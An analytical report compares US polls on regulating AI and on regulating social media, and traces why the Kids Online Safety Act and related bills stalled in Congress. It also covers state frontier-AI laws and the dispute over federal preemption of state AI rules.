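# US polls on regulating AI and social media, and whether public demand predicts federal law

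## What the polls on AI and on social media asked and found

Since 2023, large majorities of Americans have told pollsters that they want the government to do more about artificial intelligence (AI). In nearly every survey, these majorities include most Republicans and most Democrats. Social media, the obvious precedent, is discouraging for anyone who expects a law to follow. Majorities have backed various rules for social media for years, but Congress has passed few of them and no general law. Whether AI goes the same way depends on politics and, more basically, on whether the public has asked for the same thing, and as firmly, in both cases.

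### Samples, margins and forced choices

Most of the figures below come from one of two kinds of sample. The first is a probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, runs a well-known one. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) explains that Pew mails invitations to addresses chosen at random from the Postal Service's files, asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to join, and gives a tablet and an internet connection to members who have none at home. Pew then weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population on gender, race, education, party and other traits. Even with this careful method, most of the people invited never answer a given survey. In February 2024, 91% of the panelists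 Pew approached completed the survey, but the response rate drops to 3% when the count includes everyone who declined to join or later left the panel.

An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered online, and the pollster weights the sample to resemble the population. The polling firm YouGov uses such panels, and its *Industry Regulation* (2026) weights respondents by age, race, education and 2024 vote, among other traits. Nobody knows how likely a given adult was to end up in such a sample, so its accuracy depends on whether those traits account for the differences between people who sign up for web surveys and people who don't. Those differences are a reasonable concern when the question is about technology.

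The margin of error covers only the chance error from drawing a random sample. For a share *p* among *n* people drawn at random, it is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level, and pollsters widen it to allow for weighting. For Pew's July 2023 survey of 5,057 people, the formula gives 1.4 points for a share near one half, and Pew stated 1.7. If Pew repeated that survey a hundred times, about 95 of the results would be within 1.7 points of the result it would get by asking every adult the same question. The margin doesn't include error from the question's wording, the questions that came before it or people's refusal to take part. Opt-in pollsters also report a margin, but they assume that weighted volunteers behave like a random sample.

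In a forced-choice question, respondents pick between two stated policies, often with "not sure" allowed. This format is useful because choosing one policy means giving up the other. But the result shows only a preference between those two policies, and replacing one of them can change it a great deal.

### What Americans say about regulating AI

The often-cited 67% from Pew's first reading, in 2023, comes from a question about chatbots rather than AI at large. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023) shows that Pew asked it only of the 3,813 respondents who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, about three quarters of its sample. Of those people, 67% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots, and 31% that it would go too far.

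In August 2024 Pew asked about AI in general and did not limit the question to people who knew ChatGPT. About six in ten adults worried more that the government would not go far enough, according to McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. That looks like a fall from 67% but probably isn't one. The 2023 respondents had no "not sure" to choose, whereas 16% were uncertain in 2024. Leave those people out and roughly seven in ten of the rest chose "not far enough", much as before. In a companion chapter, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, give the split by party: 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, counting independents with the party they lean toward. (Most respondents also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.)

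In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% chose rules and 9% chose speed. Wording alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, and English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) found majorities for regulation when they put a similar trade-off to YouGov panels in several Western countries, including the United States. Still, Gallup named no particular rule, and it is easier to endorse "maintaining" rules than "enacting" them. In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the US government to write rules for private companies, and 53%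 thought companies should work out a shared set among themselves. The follow-up, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), draws on 3,152 adults surveyed in June 2026. Its summary covers use, trust and training but gives no new figure for the choice between rules and speed.

Other pollsters have mostly asked simpler questions, such as whether people want more or less regulation, or whether there is too much or too little. They include the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026); Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); the University of Southern California (USC), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026); and YouGov again, in *AI* (2026). The lowest figure in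 the table below came from a question about a specific institution, a federal agency to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors a cautious approach to deploying AI, had YouGov ask voters that question in July 2023, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported the result that August.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question (pollster's own words in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
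| Pew Research Center | July 17–23, 2023 | 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT; probability panel | "As chatbots like ChatGPT become more widespread, which is your greater concern?" | Not far enough 67%, too far 31% |
| AIPI/YouGov | July 18–21, 2023 | 1,001 voters | Support or oppose a federal agency regulating AI | Support 56%, oppose 14% |
| Pew Research Center | August 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 adults; probability panel | Greater concern: government going too far, or not far enough, in regulating AI | Not far enough about 60%, unsure 16% |
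| Gallup | April 25–May 5, 2025 | Nationally representative sample of adults | Maintain safety and security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop quickly with fewer rules | Rules 80%, speed 9%, unsure 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens; ±3.5 points | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
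| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be…?" (five options) | More regulated 75%, no change 9%, less 4% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Americans nationally | More or less regulation of AI | More 66%, less 12% |
| USC | October 2026 | 2,980 Americans | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI | Too little 76% |

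The polls all point in the same direction, but their levels differ widely. In June 2026 the Center Square, a news service, found that only 53% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought there was "too little" government regulation of AI, as Columbia Gorge News (2026) reported. The corresponding figures were 77% and 53% in Annenberg's poll a few months earlier, and 86% and 68% in USC's a few months later. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the 31-point spread among Republicans. It probably comes from differences in the samples, the answer options and the surrounding questions, and USC asked its question in a survey for a podcast on data centers and trust. The 11-point gap between Annenberg's 65% and USC's 76% is therefore poor evidence that opinion changed during 2026. Navigator's trend is better evidence because it compares results from the same pollster. It shows support for more regulation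 rising six points between December 2025 and October 2026.

A poll using a probability panel found similar results on a related question. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults told the AP-NORC Center in September that AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. People who think so don't necessarily want a law, but the result suggests that the unease isn't limited to volunteers on opt-in panels.

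### What a change of wording does

The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) June 2026 survey is useful mainly because AIPI asked different versions of its questions. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results for 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. AIPI wrote the questionnaire itself and presents the results in a way that favors its position. One chart title states that every oversight measure clears 65% among Republicans, but the fuller list a page earlier shows government-led safety standards at 61% and coordination with allies at 49%. Still, any bias in the sample should affect all versions of a question about equally, so the differences between versions are more informative than any single number.

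Majorities supported federal oversight of advanced AI in all eight framings, but support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question. The highest figure came from a forced choice between mandatory safety and security standards and no regulation, which 8% chose. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI from evading human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. More realistic alternatives drew more support. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The lowest figure came from a question that simply asked whether respondents supported or opposed federal national-security testing, which 23% opposed.

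Support for bans depended even more on the alternative offered. Voters preferred banning local data centers to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. AIPI then kept the wording of the ban but changed the alternative to data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, including safety requirements, transparency rules and worker retraining. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centers. The gap was larger for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which 63% chose over no regulation and 21% chose over mandatory standards. Quoting either figure alone would be accurate but could mislead readers. But support for the option without rules never exceeded 21% in any pairing.

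Support for preemption (a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject) also varied with how pollsters asked about it. When AIPI offered three options, 16% chose to bar states from regulating AI, 50% chose to let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20% chose to let states set their own rules indefinitely. YouGov had asked in the spring simply whether people supported or opposed the federal government blocking state AI laws, and 31% were in favor, 40% were against and 30% were not sure. AIPI's middle option probably attracted some people who only weakly supported preemption, though the two polls' samples also differed.

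AIPI's most striking result, 86% support for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, deserves less weight than the results of the forced-choice questions. Respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with such statements.

### Technology companies and social media

On social media, Pew's longest-running regulation question is about "major technology companies", a category that also includes sellers of phones, software and other products. The share wanting more government regulation of these companies was 51% in 2018, 47% in 2020, 56% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 51% in 2024, so it fell below half in two of the five polls. Pew Research Center's *56% of Americans support more regulation of major technology companies* (2021) reports the highest of these figures.

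Support for more regulation of the big technology companies then fell most sharply on the right. Pew Research Center found that it dropped from 59% in 2021 to 35% in 2022 among conservative Republicans. In 2020, 48% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were in favor; by 2024, the figures were 45% and 60%. Anderson reports that in the 2024 survey, 64% of Americans thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country and 78% thought social media companies had too much power in politics, yet only about half wanted more regulation.

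The majorities differ in size when polls ask about children. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) compares a survey of 9,750 adults from May 26 to June 1, 2026 with one from the fall of 2023, both on Pew's probability panel.

| Measure | Support, 2023 | Support, 2026 | Oppose, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for minors to open an account | 81% | 85% | 7% |
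| Age verification for all users | 71% | 78% | 10% |
| Limits on minors' time on social media | 69% | 78% | 10% or less |
| Ban on social media for anyone under 16 | not available | 56% | 21% |

Republicans and Democrats support all four proposals at similar rates. Parental consent has the support of 89% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats, and the under-16 ban has the support of 59% and 54%. Support has also grown since 2023 for each of the three proposals that were polled again, partly because fewer people are unsure. The share unsure about age verification fell from 18% to 12%, while opposition hardly changed.

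The wording of these questions limits their use for predicting legislation. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether respondents would support or oppose "social media companies" requiring consent or verifying age, and a person could support that without wanting a federal law. Gallup's 97% support for AI rules has the same weakness, since about half of its respondents were happy for companies to write the rules together. The ban on under-16s sounds most like a law, and it has the least support and the most people unsure (23%).

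### The same question about both technologies

Navigator found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Pew's 2024 figures for major technology companies were 51% and 16%. The answer options were similar, but the fifteen-point gap in support for more regulation is not a reliable comparison, because the surveys were 32 months apart, used different samples and asked about different subjects.

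YouGov offers a better comparison. It has asked adult citizens three times since 2023 whether each industry on a long list, including AI and social media, should be more regulated, less regulated or left as it is. The February 2023 figures come from YouGov's write-up, and the later ones come from its *Regulation of Industries* (2024) and the 2026 survey already mentioned.

| Industry | More regulation, February 2023 | September 2024 | March 2026 |
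|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 57% | 72% | 79% |
| Social media | 57% | 60% | 69% |

Support for more regulation started at the same level for AI and social media. Support for regulating AI then rose 15 points in nineteen months, while views on most industries barely changed, as YouGov (2024) noted. Support for regulating social media rose later and more slowly, and by March 2026 the two ranked first and second on the list. The gap between them is larger in the strongest answer than in total support, with 59% wanting AI "much more" regulated and 37% saying the same of social media. The gap in total support is also wider among Republicans than in the population, with 77% of Republicans wanting more regulation of AI and 61% wanting more regulation of social media.

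These are opt-in samples, and each respondent in 2026 saw only 25 of the 45 industries, so 683 people answered about AI and 695 about social media. Allowing for YouGov's weighting, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about six points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An effect of the question's context is harder to rule out. When YouGov asked about AI on its own two weeks later, 48% chose "much more regulated", compared with 59% when AI was in the list. Perhaps AI looks more alarming in a list that includes dairy and railroads. Social media was in the same list, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either figure alone.

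The 2026 list also included "technology" as a separate industry, and 53% wanted more regulation of it, 16 points fewer than for social media. In 2023 the gap was eight points, 49% against 57%. Pew's 51% for "major technology companies" in 2024 is close to the figures for "technology", which suggests that Pew's series understates how many Americans want more regulation of social media in particular.

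## The case that social media predicts inaction on AI

In February 2023, when YouGov's respondents were as keen to regulate AI as social media, Congress already had a poor record on social media. At a Senate hearing on AI with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, three months later, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. In a 2024 essay for MIT Technology Review, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI companies have many of the commercial incentives that went unregulated in social media.

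All three meant the comparison as a warning, but it also works as a forecast. The strongest support for the forecast is how favorable the conditions for a social media law were. The proposed rules protected children, and parents who blame platforms for a child's death came to Congress to ask for them. Both parties said they agreed. In June 2026 Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said that Americans were demanding action. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), which quoted his statement, called the lack of an agreed compromise a familiar problem in tech policy. If Congress couldn't pass a general law under those conditions, it seems unlikely to pass one for AI, where many of the feared harms haven't happened yet. The strength of that inference depends on what stopped the social media law.

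### KOSA from 2022 to 2026

The best test case is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill built around a duty of care, a legal obligation for platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in February 2022 after five subcommittee hearings on social media companies, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Blackburn's office. The bill would also make platforms turn on their strongest privacy settings by default, give parents new controls and submit to independent audits.

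The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects, but in the summer of 2024 Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Paul told Communications Daily that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was free to bring the bill to the floor through the slower regular process (*Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids' Bill*, 2024). Schumer did, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 on July 30. A House committee approved a modified version that September, but House leaders never scheduled a floor vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

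Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in May 2025, and about three quarters of the Senate eventually cosponsored it. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee combined a weaker version of KOSA with eleven other bills in the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), which it approved on a party-line vote in March 2026. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, then negotiated a new text with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House passed it on June 29 by 267 to 117. House leaders had used an expedited procedure that requires two thirds of those voting, so the bill received only 11 more votes than it needed.

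On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA again by a unanimous voice vote (CT Mirror, 2026), though a voice vote leaves no count and can hide some reluctance. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, said the same day that he worried officials would use the law against LGBTQ+ young people (Senator Edward Markey's office, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026).

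Shortly before the recess for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that Paul objected, which was enough to block the request. The bill was apparently still waiting for a floor vote in early December. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse for a second time.

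Paul was not the main obstacle to KOSA. His objection in 2024 only took up Senate floor time, which Schumer was willing to give. With some 75 cosponsors, the bill very probably still had the votes in the Senate in 2026, but it had no place on a crowded election-year calendar, and the House was unwilling to accept it.

### The duty of care and preemption

By the summer of 2026, the House and Senate bills had much in common. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, lists three main criticisms of the House's March text and finds that the June text addressed two of them. The table compares the versions at that point.

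| | Senate KOSA | House KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Use reasonable care in designing features, to prevent and mitigate listed harms | Maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address listed harms |
| Listed harms | Include eating disorders, depression and anxiety, compulsive use, sexual abuse | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, financial scams |
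| When a platform must treat a user as a minor | Circumstances fairly imply that it knows | It knows or should have known |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed, but the effect on lawsuits is in dispute |

The first two rows account for most of the deadlock. Under the House text, a platform complies by having reasonable policies on a short list of harms. According to Mondaq's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*, forty state attorneys general objected that many companies already have such policies and children still get hurt. The Senate text would let enforcers ask whether a product's design, such as an endless feed, was careless. It would also cover mental health, which draws the strongest free-speech objections.

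The March version of the KIDS Act would have displaced state laws on similar subjects. The June version was supposed to settle the preemption dispute by allowing any state law that protects minors more, and Pallone described it as "a floor, not the ceiling". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, disagreed. She said its preemption language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Both could be right if the text protects stricter state statutes but leaves doubt about ordinary injury suits.

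This helps explain why senators who had worked for four years on a children's safety bill would turn one down. Blackburn said the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version. Part of this was surely bargaining. But platforms had recently lost cases in New Mexico and California, and if Cantwell read the bill correctly, it could leave injured families worse off than no federal law would. Many House members, meanwhile, preferred no law to a duty of care that they thought unconstitutional. So each chamber could have a large majority for some law while no single text had a majority in both.

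COPPA 2.0, which would extend a 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers, ran into similar trouble despite being less controversial. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) reports that it passed the Senate unanimously in March and then stalled in the House. The House later passed its own version as part of the KIDS Act, which tied the bill to the dispute over KOSA.

The forecast depends on Congress having refused what voters asked for, and this evidence doesn't quite show that. The polls rarely cover a duty of care. Neither bill included a general requirement for parental consent before a minor opens an account, which was the most popular proposal in Pew's surveys, and neither included a ban for under-16s. When Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, proposed such a ban, her committee replaced it with parental consent for processing data. So KOSA's failure is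 good evidence that agreement on a goal doesn't produce a law, but weaker evidence about whether Congress ignores specific public demands.

### Content moderation, lobbying and the courts

Outside child safety, Republicans have mostly accused platforms of removing too much content, and Democrats have mostly accused them of removing too little. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from taking down certain posts or banning certain users. That year, Democratic senators proposed stripping platforms of legal protection when their algorithms promoted health misinformation during a public health emergency. Both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for repealing Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. "Reform" therefore had many supporters in both parties, but they wanted incompatible changes to the law.

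KOSA's sponsors tried to avoid this by regulating design and leaving content alone. Blumenthal calls the bill "content neutral" and says enforcers couldn't sue over speech. But the worry returned over who would enforce it. Markey's statement was about the Federal Trade Commission under Trump, while Paul's objection in 2024 was about censorship.

KOSA's sponsors also blame money. After the August vote, Blackburn said the bill would become law "in spite of all the money that they have" (Liu 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Blumenthal and Cantwell argued that House Republicans had weakened their bill under pressure from big technology companies (Casper 2026, *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act*). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disclosed spending about $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $19.3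 million in 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office in March 2026.

Those disclosures cover everything Meta lobbied on, from taxes to AI, and don't show what the money achieved. The companies were also divided, since Microsoft, Snap and X had endorsed KOSA. The best circumstantial evidence that lobbying mattered is that the House settled on the version the industry minds less. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) quotes NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, calling the House bill "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime". But NetChoice thought the House bill was unconstitutional too. Lobbying probably made the House more resistant to a duty of care, though members who sincerely feared for free speech would have voted the same way.

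The free-speech argument is a serious one. If a platform is liable for failing to prevent anxiety or eating disorders, it has a reason to remove lawful posts that someone might later blame for them. Paul made this kind of argument in a July 2024 floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record under *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), the unrelated bill that senators were using as the vehicle for KOSA. He called the duty of care unprecedented and warned of unintended consequences. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, also opposed the House bill, which removed that duty, arguing that the First Amendment doesn't let the government redesign places where people speak.

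Courts gave these critics a lot of support, at least until 2025. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to the Florida and Texas laws back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. In the spring of 2025, federal judges struck down an Ohio law that required parental consent for social media accounts and an Arkansas law that required both parental consent and age checks. Sieff, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress*, describe the states' efforts over five years as "largely failed". They are lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, a firm that has represented NetChoice against California, so they are not neutral.

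Their description also leaves out how the rulings shifted. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on pornography sites. In August it let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In September a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law limiting personalized feeds for minors, and in November another let Florida enforce its restrictions on young teenagers' accounts. The risk of losing in court is real but doesn't explain congressional inaction by itself. State legislatures faced the same risk and passed laws anyway, and 91 senators voted for KOSA before the case law became more favorable.

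### The laws that did pass

Two federal laws complicate the forecast. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, 270 days to sell the app's US business, with a possible 90-day extension. If it didn't, app stores and web-hosting companies would have to stop serving TikTok in the United States or face heavy fines. The stated purpose was to keep the Chinese government from getting Americans' data or shaping what they saw, which lawmakers could support even if they disagreed about content moderation. The law also imposed nothing on American social media platforms, and House leaders put it in a package with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which the Senate passed by 79 to 18. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. Trump then postponed enforcement several times, until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the US business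 in January 2026.

Public demand does little to explain why Congress passed the TikTok law. Pew found that support for a ban had dropped from 50% in March 2023 to 38% that autumn, before Congress acted. The law shows that Congress can regulate social media, but it doesn't support the view that majorities in polls are what lead Congress to act.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Senate passed the bill without objection and the House by 409 to 2. The bill had a narrow target that almost nobody defends, and the First Lady, Melania Trump, backed it. Meta and other large platforms also supported it, and they could comply by running a removal process without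 redesigning their products. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would take down lawful material to meet the deadline, but unlike the critics of KOSA, they had few allies in Congress.

Even narrowly targeted bills can stall. A related bill, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, passed the Senate in January 2026. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the House had still not taken it up by mid-November. Supporters of another measure, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, had got it into a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. Like the TikTok law, it may pass because of the larger bill it is attached to.

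Counting only federal statutes also leaves out what states have done. Florida's 2024 law bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. New York passed a law the same year restricting personalized feeds for minors. These laws and the court cases in New Mexico and California show that government has acted on social media, though unevenly and often under challenge. But there is still no general federal law. In Fairplay's *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026), Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group, said that KOSA would be the most important new law protecting children online in nearly 30 years. His comparison also reflects how little Congress has done since the 1998 privacy law.

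### Which obstacles carry over to AI

The procedural obstacles apply fully to AI. One senator can force any AI bill to compete for floor time, and the two chambers can pass different versions without reconciling them. Some AI rules were already stuck in this way by late 2026. The KIDS Act includes requirements for chatbots that talk to minors, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists two chatbot bills that the committee approved on the same day as KOSA. AI policy on children is nearly the same case as social media, because the same committees are handling the same kind of bill.

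Preemption looks like a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for social media. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was offering to support three measures in exchange for blocking state AI laws. The measures were KOSA, a separate bill against unauthorized digital replicas, and federal age verification. Blackburn worked on that deal. Cantwell objected to tying children's safety to "bad AI policy", and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, had already accused House Republicans of using a toothless KOSA to get a permanent ban on state AI laws. The trade could in principle produce a law on both subjects, but it also gives opponents of either half a reason to block the whole deal.

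AI companies also spend money to oppose regulation, as social media companies have, and they have put more of it directly into elections. One of their groups had raised over $100 million by November 2025 to oppose state AI rules and support friendly candidates, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

Of the obstacles to regulating social media, the dispute over content moderation applies least to AI. A rule requiring a company to test whether its model can help someone build a weapon doesn't affect whose posts stay up, so Republicans and Democrats have less reason to want opposite versions of it. But politicians also argue about political bias in chatbots, and in July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal procurement.

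An AI law about testing and security would avoid much of the First Amendment trouble that KOSA ran into, but one about chatbots and children would face most of it. Rules on what a chatbot may say to a teenager invite the same challenge as KOSA, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a suit over a boy's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Requirements to secure a model against theft or report accidents are easier to defend as regulation of conduct. Mandatory public disclosure is riskier, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate categories such as hate speech.

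## The case that demand for AI rules will become law

People who expect a federal AI law know that Congress is slow and that a few members can hold up a bill, but they think public pressure will overcome this. They also think the pressure is stronger on AI than it was on social media. The simplest version of the argument comes from an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, whose *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) notes that polls often show majority support for a policy well before it becomes law. Its examples are marijuana legalization, term limits and universal health insurance. These don't help the argument much, because Congress hasn't legalized marijuana, limited its members' terms or made health insurance universal. Many states did legalize marijuana, so the pattern may describe states better than Congress.

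Trahan (2026) makes a better case in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a lead author of the best-known House bill on advanced AI. She argues that voters backed AI rules in the midterms, that state laws have shown that such rules can work, and that members of both parties now take the dangers seriously.

The parties seem closer on AI than they were on content moderation. In YouGov's polling, Republicans were keener to regulate AI than social media. The privacy lawyer David Stauss says that AI regulation "has become a bipartisan issue", according to Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Politicians and commentators also treat the handling of social media as a mistake to avoid, as Blumenthal did in 2023. After the midterms, the technology columnist Casey Newton warned the new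 Democratic majority against repeating it. He argued that years of debate in Congress had left judges and juries to regulate the platforms, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

Neither point is strong evidence. Members of Congress have regretted their record on social media for years without improving it, and KOSA did not become law even though 91 senators from both parties voted for it. The optimists' case therefore depends mostly on what governments have already done about AI.

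### What the states have enacted

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares their terms.

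| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
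| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |

These are mainly disclosure laws. A company writes its own plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone cause mass deaths, and the state can fine it for failing to publish the plan. None of the laws requires a license or lets officials stop a release. Illinois goes furthest by requiring outside audits. Trahan points out that many of the leading AI companies are still in California, which is some evidence against the warning that state rules would drive them away, though they have spent only eleven months under a law that mainly requires disclosure.

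These laws are hard to credit to public opinion. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, yet most polls find that Republicans also favor more regulation. If demand were enough, Texas and Florida should have similar laws. Stauss says that several Republican-controlled states have passed AI laws but that Democratic states' laws reach further, and that the Trump administration helped defeat bills in Utah and Florida. Which party governs a state seems to matter more than public opinion, although broad support probably made the laws safer to vote for.

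States have regulated social media too, and no general federal law followed, so state action also doesn't distinguish AI from social media. State AI laws could still help a federal law pass by giving companies a reason to want one national rule instead of many state ones. But companies have had the same reason to want a federal privacy law since California passed its own in 2018, and Congress hasn't passed a general one.

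### The fight over preemption

Congress's clearest vote on AI was on whether to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that restricted AI models and systems. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The Senate was less united than that count suggests. Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort, and then withdrew her support. After she did, Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. State officials, including 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, had also lobbied hard. The result matched public opinion, but senators would have had reason to listen to their governors even if voters had been indifferent.

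The White House then tried to put a moratorium into the annual defense bill. When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In AIPI's later poll, only 16% of voters chose to bar states from regulating AI, so the president acted against what looks like a clear majority. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue or withhold money, but it can't repeal a state law, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

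In the next attempt, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered something in return. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could have kept laws on how people use or deploy AI. But the California, New York and Illinois laws are mostly about development, and Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" them.

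In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had federal duties much like those in the state laws. The draft went further than the states on audits by requiring each large developer to hire a federally licensed auditor, within a year and every six months after that, to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

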